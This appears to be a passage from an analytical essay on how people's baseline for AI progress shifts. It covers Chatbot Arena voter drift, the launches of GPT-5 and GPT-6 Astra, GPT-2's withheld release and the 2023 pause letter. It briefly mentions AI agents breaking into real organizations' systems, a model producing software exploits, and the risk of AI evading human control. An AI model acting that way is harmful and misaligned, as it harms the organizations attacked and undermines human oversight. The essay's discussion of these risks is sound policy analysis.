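Some evidence suggests that questions do get harder. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding. Part of that increase may come from a new labelling model, which found 60% of the hard prompts in a test set where the old one found 49%. The log that Chen and colleagues used doesn't have this problem, because one model labelled all its questions by the same criteria.

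The website's programmers also edited the voting page 56 times during the period, and eleven of the edits were large. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points at the large edits, and by just as much at 36 dates that Chen and colleagues chose for comparison. Rejections still rose at a rate of 1.03 points a month within the stretches between edits, most of which lasted only a few days.

### Old voters and new ones

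The same voters on Arena became harsher over time. This differs from a common reason that ratings of an unchanged product fall, which is that enthusiasts buy first and more critical customers come later. Among the 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Among a smaller group who judged the same pair more than a month apart, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month.

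Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than people who arrived in May 2023. They can't have picked up this higher standard by voting on the site, so it presumably came from the AI they had used or heard about elsewhere.

Both results are weaker than they sound, because the log identifies voters by network address. Several people in an office can share one address, and one person who votes from home and on a phone can have two. Someone who returns from a new address after a hundred votes counts as a newcomer, which would make newcomers look harsher than they are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that later arrivals may differ in who they are as well as in what they have seen.

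Chen and colleagues found no evidence that voters were harsher just after seeing an excellent model, as they might be if better AI raises people's standards. The site chooses the models, so the test was almost like an experiment. When the better model in a voter's previous comparison was 100 points stronger, the next rejection was 0.11 points less likely, which is indistinguishable from zero. The arrival of new top models had mixed effects. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by 5 points when GPT-4o appeared that May.

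This fits a standard that builds up slowly from many experiences. It also means that Chen and colleagues never observed better AI raising anyone's standard. The average strength of the models on the site rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew over those months, such as familiarity with chatbots' typical mistakes, could have caused the same trend. To settle this, they propose an experiment in which researchers give some people stronger AI and others weaker AI, then ask everyone to rate the same saved answers.

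Research on synthetic speech provides an older parallel. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) had 304 new listeners rate recordings from competitions held between 2008 and 2020 on a scale of 1 to 5. Within each competition, the new scores put the systems in nearly the original order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, but typically differed from the original scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) compared systems from 2013 with modern ones. ADAPT's summary of the team's later experiments, *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, concludes that the usual score "behaves more like a relative score". However, these listeners heard good and bad systems in the same session, so their scores may reflect the immediate contrast that Chen and colleagues looked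 for and did not find.

### A model that stays the same

Because the drift affects all models at once, researchers can measure it on frozen models and subtract it from the results for others. Suppose voters reject a chatbot's answers 15% of the time in January and 22% in May, while the rejection rate for a set of frozen reference models rises by 6 points. Only one point of the chatbot's 7-point increase then needs a separate explanation.

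Chen and colleagues tried this on the eighteen frozen models with the most data. Seventeen had a significant rise in rejections, so a company watching any one of them would have concluded that it was getting worse. The average rise was 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the monthly changes in pairs that did not include the model, the average fell to 0.19. The correction would also remove the effect of harder questions if those affected all models equally. That makes the correction more useful in practice, but it also means that its success is not evidence that the voters changed rather than the questions.

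LMArena already uses a frozen reference for its ranking, fixing the score of one open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and calculating all other scores relative to it. This keeps the scale in place, but comparisons can shift for other reasons. In 2025 the site began to let people continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer passed on to the next two models. When LMArena counted these later rounds, the scores of all Google's Gemini models fell. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects more broadly that old comparisons stop representing present performance as questions change and models are retired.

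### From quality to fear

A "both are bad" vote expresses dissatisfaction with quality. The study is good evidence that such judgements adapt, but it has no data on whether people pay attention to AI, worry about it or want it limited by law. Arena's voters, who compare chatbots for fun, are also unlike the general public.

It is unclear whether the result should make people more or less supportive of a limit. If people's idea of ordinary AI follows the best models, an older model may seem less impressive and less frightening. But someone who keeps finding AI's answers unacceptable might trust it less and want stricter rules. The result could more plausibly affect politics through beliefs about progress. A lawmaker who judged AI by how satisfied its users were would have seen almost no change between May 2023 and August 2024, and might have concluded that a limit on much stronger AI could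 wait.

Yet when Arena's voters saw a stronger and a weaker model side by side, they still preferred the stronger one. To measure AI progress publicly, a statistics office could use the same kind of comparison. Each year, it could give the newest model and a frozen one the same questions, and ask people to choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote which. The frozen model should have open weights so that no company can withdraw it, the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen ran their longer Turing tests. Eventually the new model would win almost every time (a lead of 800 points means an expected score of 99%), so the office would need to add newer reference models and link their scores to those of the older ones.

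Chen and colleagues suggest asking, for every pair, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, and publishing the corrected figures beside the raw ones. The raw figures matter because people's needs may really have grown. Their data end in August 2024. By February 2026 Arena, as the site is now called, had collected more than five million votes, so somebody could check whether standards have kept rising. A comparison used for a limit on AI would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as helpful answers. Visitors to a chatbot website can't judge dangerous abilities by reading two replies, so specialists would have to run the tests and keep the old model's results next to the new ones.

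## The launches of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra

Chatbot Arena's voters judged models that had not changed, but people at a launch judge how much a new model improves on something else, so their verdict depends on what they compare it with. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4, and within two weeks several prominent publications suggested that AI was no longer improving much. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models had stalled. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's "modest gains" pointed to a slowdown. The Financial Times's *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) reported that many people saw an incremental improvement where OpenAI had promised a big step.

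*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, argues that these verdicts rest on an unequal comparison. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, but they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

When Obsolete asked New Scientist's reporter which benchmarks showed a smaller leap for GPT-5, he named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67%, and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. But after GPT-4, only 14 points were left to gain on MMLU, so no model could have repeated the earlier 42-point rise.

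METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of programming task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This measure was still far from any ceiling in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculates that the horizon grew 36-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It therefore doubled every 6.6 months in the first period and every 6.2 months in the second. METR's revised estimates from 2026 put the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 higher, at roughly 50- to 60-fold.

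### Small steps and fast growth

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In one edition of the index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. That 24.2-point rise took twelve record-setting releases, or about 2 points each. GPT-5 beat the previous record holder, OpenAI's o3-pro, by 2.0 points, so its gain was about average.

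The details depend on the edition. In a later one, Epoch AI gives slightly different scores, and only ten releases set a record:

| Record holder | Released | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
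| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

On this index, GPT-5's step is the third largest of the ten, but the 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, so the two models are barely distinguishable. GPT-4 had made a much bigger impression on people who were used to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It scored 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 that Epoch lists for June 2023.

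Frequent releases make each step smaller without slowing overall progress. Epoch estimates that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, one new record a year would mean a step of 14 points, while one every seven weeks would mean steps averaging 1.9 points. Seven weeks is the median time that a model has held the record since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

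This can hide even an acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the record rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. If growth speeds up by 90% while the time between records falls from a year to seven weeks, the average step shrinks to about a quarter of its former size. In the simple model where the baseline follows the present, an observer always noticed an acceleration because the periods had a fixed length. People who instead update their baseline at every release can experience faster progress as a series of smaller, less interesting steps.

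The actual steps were much less even than this arithmetic suggests. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, and the model that overtook it scored only 0.3 points higher, so the small steps of early 2024 reflect slow progress at the frontier. More than half of the total rise came with o1-mini and o1, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Few people used reasoning models before GPT-5. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users did so on a given day.

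This is a problem for the idea that the public had got used to the intermediate steps. Reviewers and enthusiasts had tried most of the models in the table, but someone who had only used GPT-4o would have gone straight from a model scoring about 129 to one scoring 150, and should have been astonished.

### Glitches, promises and real limits

Ordinary users were not astonished partly because many of them didn't get the model that scored 150. OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's menu of models with a router, software that chose a version of GPT-5 for each question, and the router malfunctioned on the first day. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick's complaint that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. On one public ranking, GPT-5's strongest setting ranked first and its weakest ranked below GPT-4.1, a model from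 that April. Users who got the weak version and saw little progress may have judged it accurately.

OpenAI also withdrew the older models without warning. Thousands of people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, and within a week Altman restored it for paying subscribers, as CTech reports. Many missed its warmer manner. Rising standards do not easily explain this reaction, since these users wanted an older, less capable model back.

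Altman had raised expectations himself by calling GPT-5 "a significant step along the path to AGI" and likening a conversation with it to consulting an expert who has a PhD. The name also suggested a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Obsolete points out that OpenAI could have given that name to the reasoning model it announced in December 2024, which made double-digit gains on some of the hardest tests. People can be disappointed that a product falls short of its advertising without any shift in their idea of what is normal. The two explanations overlap, though. Obsolete attributes the high expectations partly to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out within four months of each other and led people to expect shocks.

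The critics also had substantive reasons. Cal Newport, who wrote the New Yorker article, argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved broadly because companies trained larger models on more text, but that this method later brought diminishing returns. He writes in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary on his website, that companies then turned to further training for particular kinds of task, which raised benchmark scores more than general usefulness. The AI critic Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. Even Obsolete cites an experiment by METR which suggests that AI tools can make programmers less productive while seeming to help, and another in which AI code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work before it was usable. Altman himself said that month that the underlying models were still improving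 fast but that chatbots were "not going to get much better".

If so, reviewers could be wrong about AI even if they are right about their own use of ChatGPT. A person who asks for recipes and emails gets little benefit from a model that can solve harder mathematics. In *GPT-5*, a forecaster's review from the time, Wildeford found that the model had little or no lead over its rivals on several tests, but that its advance in mathematics was in line with the trend. The record on Epoch's index rose another 12.5 points by June 2026, which contradicts the suggestion that AI had hit a wall.

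All of these causes operated in the same week, and no study has measured how much each contributed. The release arithmetic shows that a moving baseline could have made fast progress look slow, but not that this is why people were disappointed.

### "Normal technology"

In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read describes users who were bored or annoyed by GPT-5 when others might have expected them to be terrified. He quotes a popular Reddit post whose writer was now "a lot less concerned" about superintelligence. The post is an example of the third link, falling concern, but it reflects only one person's view.

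The phrase in Read's title comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published four months before the launch. They proposed treating AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and not as a potential superintelligence. They meant this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They call AI "normal" even though they expect it to transform society.

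Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told these new readers that they may have misunderstood the thesis if disappointment had drawn them to it, because it doesn't predict that AI will stop improving. The thesis says that a capability affects society only after companies have built products around it, people have learned to use them, and institutions have changed their rules and habits. Each stage takes time, so the effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't count against the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned how good people's evidence was if one product update changed their view of where AI is going.

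They saw GPT-5 as a success because it greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Hardly anyone had used these models before, and GPT-5's router selected them automatically. The launch could therefore greatly change how people used AI even if it only slightly advanced what AI could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives people a reason to oppose a fixed limit on AI even if they haven't got used to its progress. They think policy should worry less about how fast capabilities grow and concentrate on how people deploy them. A lawmaker who agreed might vote against a ban on developing a certain level of AI while remaining fully aware of how far the technology had come. Thompson (2026) wrote in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that whether AI is normal in this sense was still at the center of the AI debate in May 2026.

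### What officials and investors concluded

On 9 August, two days after the launch, the White House's adviser on AI and crypto, David Sacks, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. Sacks was arguing against the theory of a rapid take-off, in which the leading AI improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. He observed that the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming specialized. He also observed that people still had to prompt the models and check their work, and concluded from this that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

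Sacks's post is a weaker example of a shifting baseline than its critics suggest. He praised the "strong improvement" in models and conceded that the situation could change. A close race is also fair evidence against a theory that predicted a runaway leader, but it is weak evidence of how capable AI has become. Five models that score between 148 and 150 are as close together as five that score between 198 and 200, so an official who watched only the gaps between companies would miss any progress the companies made together.

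Heikkilä and colleagues went further, writing that suspicions of a slowdown were "already starting to feed into US trade and tech policy". Their main example was Trump's deal to let the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chips to China. Both they and Obsolete placed the deal soon after Sacks's post. Heikkilä and colleagues also quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who thought the administration's wish to spread American AI abroad was "likely due to" less belief in a sudden take-off.

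No government decision can be traced to GPT-5's reception, and the timing of the H20 decision doesn't support a causal link. Nvidia announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5's launch, that the government had assured it of licenses to sell the H20 in China. The launch might still have affected the terms of the August deal, or Trump's remark that he would consider sales of a modified version of a more powerful chip, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. McBride was guessing at motives, and Heikkilä and colleagues themselves say that Trump was always likely to give AI regulation a low priority.

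Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that people across Washington were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would come to see preparing for much stronger AI as less urgent. Press coverage also contributed to the impression. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told the Financial Times that it made sense for people to focus on applications, and added that today's AI was "still very limited compared to what's coming". According to Obsolete, the newspaper first printed only the part about applications and restored the rest after he complained.

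Investors hardly reacted. In the weeks around the launch, Nvidia's shares were near their record high, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, had risen by more than 50% in a month. Heikkilä and colleagues found that investors cared more about ChatGPT's growing revenue than about whether AGI was close.

OpenAI itself relied on the size of a step when it decided to release gpt-oss in the same week as GPT-5. These were its first language models since GPT-2 with open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safety features. OpenAI tested whether they could help someone make biological weapons and concluded that, compared with existing open models, they "may marginally increase biological capabilities". *Obsolete* objects that a series of marginal increases can end in a model that guides someone through every step of starting a pandemic. OpenAI also tests its models against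 fixed capability thresholds, so the comparison was not its only safeguard.

Obsolete argues that there is a wider flaw in iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI in small steps so that society can adapt. The policy relies on each release informing people about the state of AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this very well, but if people dismiss every later step as trivial, they adapt to the products without preparing for where AI is heading.

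### Astra

The reception of GPT-6 Astra was almost the reverse. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on X that AGI had arrived. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns" because humanity was not ready for such a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Mint, which reports both statements, notes that people who call releases historic have their own reasons for doing so, and that the loudest of them, Huang, sells the chips the models run on. Astra had just set the record on the ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, but the foundation did not claim that it was AGI.

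Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Mint's writer saw people on Instagram post where they were when it came out, as if it were a moon landing. Two days later, the same people called Astra a watershed and seemed to have forgotten their excitement about Fable 5.1.

This anecdote describes one person's feed, and it fits only part of the normalization story. The standard for an impressive model apparently moved within 48 hours, which is how the first link, adapting judgement, would look at its fastest. But attention did not fall, because the same people were as excited by the second release as by the first, and they did not treat it as ordinary. They lost interest only in the previous model.

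Huang's claim also runs against the AI effect. He declared that the goal had been reached, rather than finding a reason why Astra's abilities didn't count as intelligence. Pachocki knew better than almost anyone how gradually the models had improved, yet he responded with more concern.

Astra was probably also an unusually large advance. Epoch AI gave it a score of 167, about 4.5 points above the 162.5 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the last record holder in the edition of the index used above. That would be the biggest step since o1 in December 2024, though Astra's own step was smaller if Fable 5.1 had already raised the record. The contrast with GPT-5 therefore fits the simple model, in which observers respond to the size of the latest change and can still be startled by a large one. But Astra also came out after a summer of AI security incidents and with OpenAI's highest rating for cyber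 risk, so its scores may not explain the alarm.

Some people felt the cumulative change in their own work. Srijan A, a software developer in Bengaluru, told Mint that he used to be able to estimate with reasonable confidence that a project would take five engineers six months. Two model releases later, he said, one or two people might manage it. He compared the models against a fixed task rather than against each other, and described disbelief and even sadness. The company founder and the investor Mint interviewed saw a new release as closer to routine, and would check whether it helped their business.

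Better evidence would have to come from counts of news stories or online searches in the weeks after each major release. Nobody seems to have published counts that allow a comparison of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Astra. A researcher would need to separate stories about capabilities from stories about glitches and hacks, and to account for the number of releases. If a record-setting launch now got half the coverage that one got in 2023, but such launches came seven times as often, total coverage would be 3.5 times as high, so the drop per launch would not show that the press had lost interest. If each launch were also only a quarter as big a step as before, each point of progress would be getting twice as much coverage as it used to.

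## GPT-2 held back in 2019, and the call to stop at GPT-4 in 2023

In two well-known cases, people tried to hold AI at the level of a named model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter that asked AI companies to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so we can see how such limits look in hindsight.

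### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt for a page or more in fluent English. Getting a good sample took a few tries, though, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version.

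OpenAI was less certain about holding back GPT-2 than people now remember. In the announcement, it called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear there. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss the consequences before they did.

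In May OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for signs of misuse in between. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions, on a scale up to 10:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
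| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the full model was that the increase over the August version "seems low". It was 0.19 points, compared with 0.84 over the May version. Comparing it with the August version made sense for this decision, because anyone who wanted to fake news articles already had that version. But the comparison left out the total rise, as did OpenAI's later reasoning about gpt-oss.

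*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but they had little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. It saw no one writing code to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues warned that governments and sophisticated criminal groups would be much harder to observe.

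The misuse was at least feasible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further until it wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In another Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had helped select GPT-2's samples, however.

Some researchers called the affair a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF said OpenAI was wrong to hint at dangers without backing up its claims, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing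 AI* (2019) also quotes Chip Huyen, an Nvidia engineer, who thought the work was too easy to copy for the staged release to do much good, but that the release might set a precedent. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

### False alarm or precedent

People often bring up GPT-2 when a company issues a new warning. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About two months later, Anthropic began selling a Mythos model with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus called this a repeat of 2019: "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who now help lead Anthropic, had both put their names to the GPT-2 announcement.

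OpenAI has also come to treat GPT-2's uneventful release as a general lesson about too much caution. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a March 2025 statement, OpenAI says it used to treat its systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the release, denied that this expectation had played any part. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could stop a release. OpenAI's statement does not go that far, and elsewhere recommends acting before risks fully materialize.

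Others treat GPT-2 as a precedent worth following. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) cites OpenAI's hope of buying time and suggests a neutral "staged release board" that could help decide who gets early access to a model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how AI companies instead added safeguards and released their models, until Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had mostly a forecast of what people might do with fluent text. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

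Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* observes that far more powerful models followed GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon", but also says that Amodei might be right this time.

The concern about GPT-2 turned out to be a false alarm, but that is little evidence that OpenAI was wrong to hold the model back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that critics had demanded immediate release when nobody knew what the effect would be. The effect turned out to be "nothing", but OpenAI learned this while it could still stop the release. The full model was delayed by nine months.

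### A pause at GPT-4

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

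Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI. The total later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before publication and people added others' names without their consent.

The letter drew objections from several sides. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose work is cited in the letter's first footnote, complained that it focused on hypothetical future dangers and neglected the harm that companies were already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some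 time.

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested training compute as a good proxy, so that a pause could cover training runs above some amount of compute. It also replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that AI companies would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue.

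No major AI company announced a pause. In May Google said that it was training a new model called Gemini, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. That month seven American companies promised the White House that they would test models for safety before release, but they did not promise to stop at any level of capability. Still, GPT-4 kept its lead until early 2024, so to an ordinary user those six months could have looked much like a pause.

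A shifting baseline can't explain why the request failed, because GPT-4 had been out for eight days when the letter appeared and many people were still astonished by it. The signatories had no power over the companies, and each company had a reason to keep going while its rivals did.

### The line today

In an autumn 2026 post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release. Many of the 180 have open weights, and nineteen can run on a modern smartphone.

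Mollick doesn't say which test decides that one model is better than another, or whether two versions of one model count twice in his total. Claude Opus 5.5 did the research, charts and citations for the post, and he describes his own part as a few suggestions and some reactions. He also writes that the length of task AI could do doubled eight times, from four minutes to 17 hours, and eight doublings of four minutes do come to about 17 hours.

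The count of 180 can't be checked that way, and reasonable choices about what counts as beating GPT-4 could change it a lot. On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, much less than the uncertainty in such scores, so a stricter rule would exclude models this close. The phone figure depends on which phone Mollick has in mind and on whether the test used the full model or the compressed copy that fits on the phone, which may perform worse. A small model can also beat GPT-4 on mathematics while knowing fewer facts.

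GPT-6 Astra scores about 41 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, roughly three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The phones also show a problem with using training compute as a proxy for ability. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of word pieces in the training text. By that rule, training a phone-sized model of 4 billion parameters on 36 trillion word pieces would take about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. If such a model outperformed GPT-4, it would exceed the GPT-4 limit in ability while using far less compute than the limit allows. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds face the same problem.

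In March 2023, a limit at GPT-4 would have ruled out only models that did not yet exist, but today it would rule out products that people use every day and files already on their phones. Campaigners can avoid this by asking for a pause at whatever model is best now, but then the limit moves with the technology, like the baseline in the simple model. The Future of Life Institute has since moved away from named models, and its 2025 statement asks for a prohibition on superintelligence.

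### What an uneventful release proves

Each time a model passes a proposed line and nothing terrible happens, people can conclude that the line was too low. How far this is justified depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose that in 2023 someone saw a 20% chance that AI would become seriously dangerous at about GPT-4's level, a 40% chance that it would do so at some higher level, and a 40% chance that it never would. Models like GPT-4 then came into wide use without a disaster. If danger at that level would certainly have led to a disaster that people noticed, this rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 50% each. The chance that stronger models will be dangerous has fallen from 60% to 50%, so the person should be somewhat less worried but has little reason to dismiss the danger.

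The risk of the next release depends on the kind of danger. If every release has the same unknown chance of causing trouble, a long run without any is reassuring. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, the chance of trouble at the next release is 1/(n + 2) after n releases without any. This is about 8% after ten such releases and 0.5% after 180.

The danger may instead begin at some unknown level of AI ability. Suppose there are ten levels, and the danger is equally likely to begin at any of them. The risk at the first level is then 10%. If the first five levels pass without harm, the danger must begin at one of the remaining five, so the risk at the sixth is 20%, double the risk at the first.

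The fear of fake news and spam is closer to the lottery, because GPT-2 could already write plausible text and the harm depended on whether people would use it. The fear that AI could evade human control is closer to the second case, because releasing models that lack the necessary abilities doesn't test it, however many there are. Most of Mollick's 180 models therefore provide almost no evidence about that fear. Only a model that sets a new record tests a new level of ability, and by his count twenty models have held the lead since GPT-4.

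The record counts against anyone who confidently predicted disaster at GPT-2's or GPT-4's level. OpenAI's 2019 fears were wrong about how capable a model had to be to cause harm, though the company still listed phishing, scams and propaganda among misuses in 2025. The signatories of 2023 mostly made a different claim, that companies should build stronger systems only once they were confident of managing the risks. The years without a catastrophe don't refute that claim, but they weaken the case for urgency, since the signatories also said the time to slow down was "now".

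"Uneventful" can also be misleading. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and automate away jobs, and such harms can grow for years without an obvious disaster. 2026 was not quiet either, since AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations that summer.

Mowshowitz argues that if AI abilities grow exponentially and people respond only to effects they can already see, they will "inevitably respond too late".

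### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's alternative to stopping at a particular model is iterative deployment. Altman argued for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), saying that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The statement also said that it might be important "at some point" to limit the growth of training compute, and the open letter quoted this back at the company a month later.

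In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also argues that if progress is continuous, the current system resembles the next one, so a company can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use and misuse this one. It concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Brundage thinks the company was already doing this with GPT-2, which it released in stages, sharing what it learned each time.

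The argument depends on the steps being small. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the models that felt like jumps, and thinks precautions that worked on one model may suddenly fail on another. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* rejects learning by release for superintelligence. MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that.

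A further objection is that gradual release accustoms people to each step. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues hoped that time to adapt would make the public more careful, and a little more mistrustful of what it read. But people can also adapt by no longer noticing the changes. In the simple model with a = 0.5, a rise of 100 points feels like 100 if it comes in one step, but never feels like more than 20 if it comes in ten steps of 10. Gradual release may therefore spare society a shock that might have persuaded lawmakers to set a limit.

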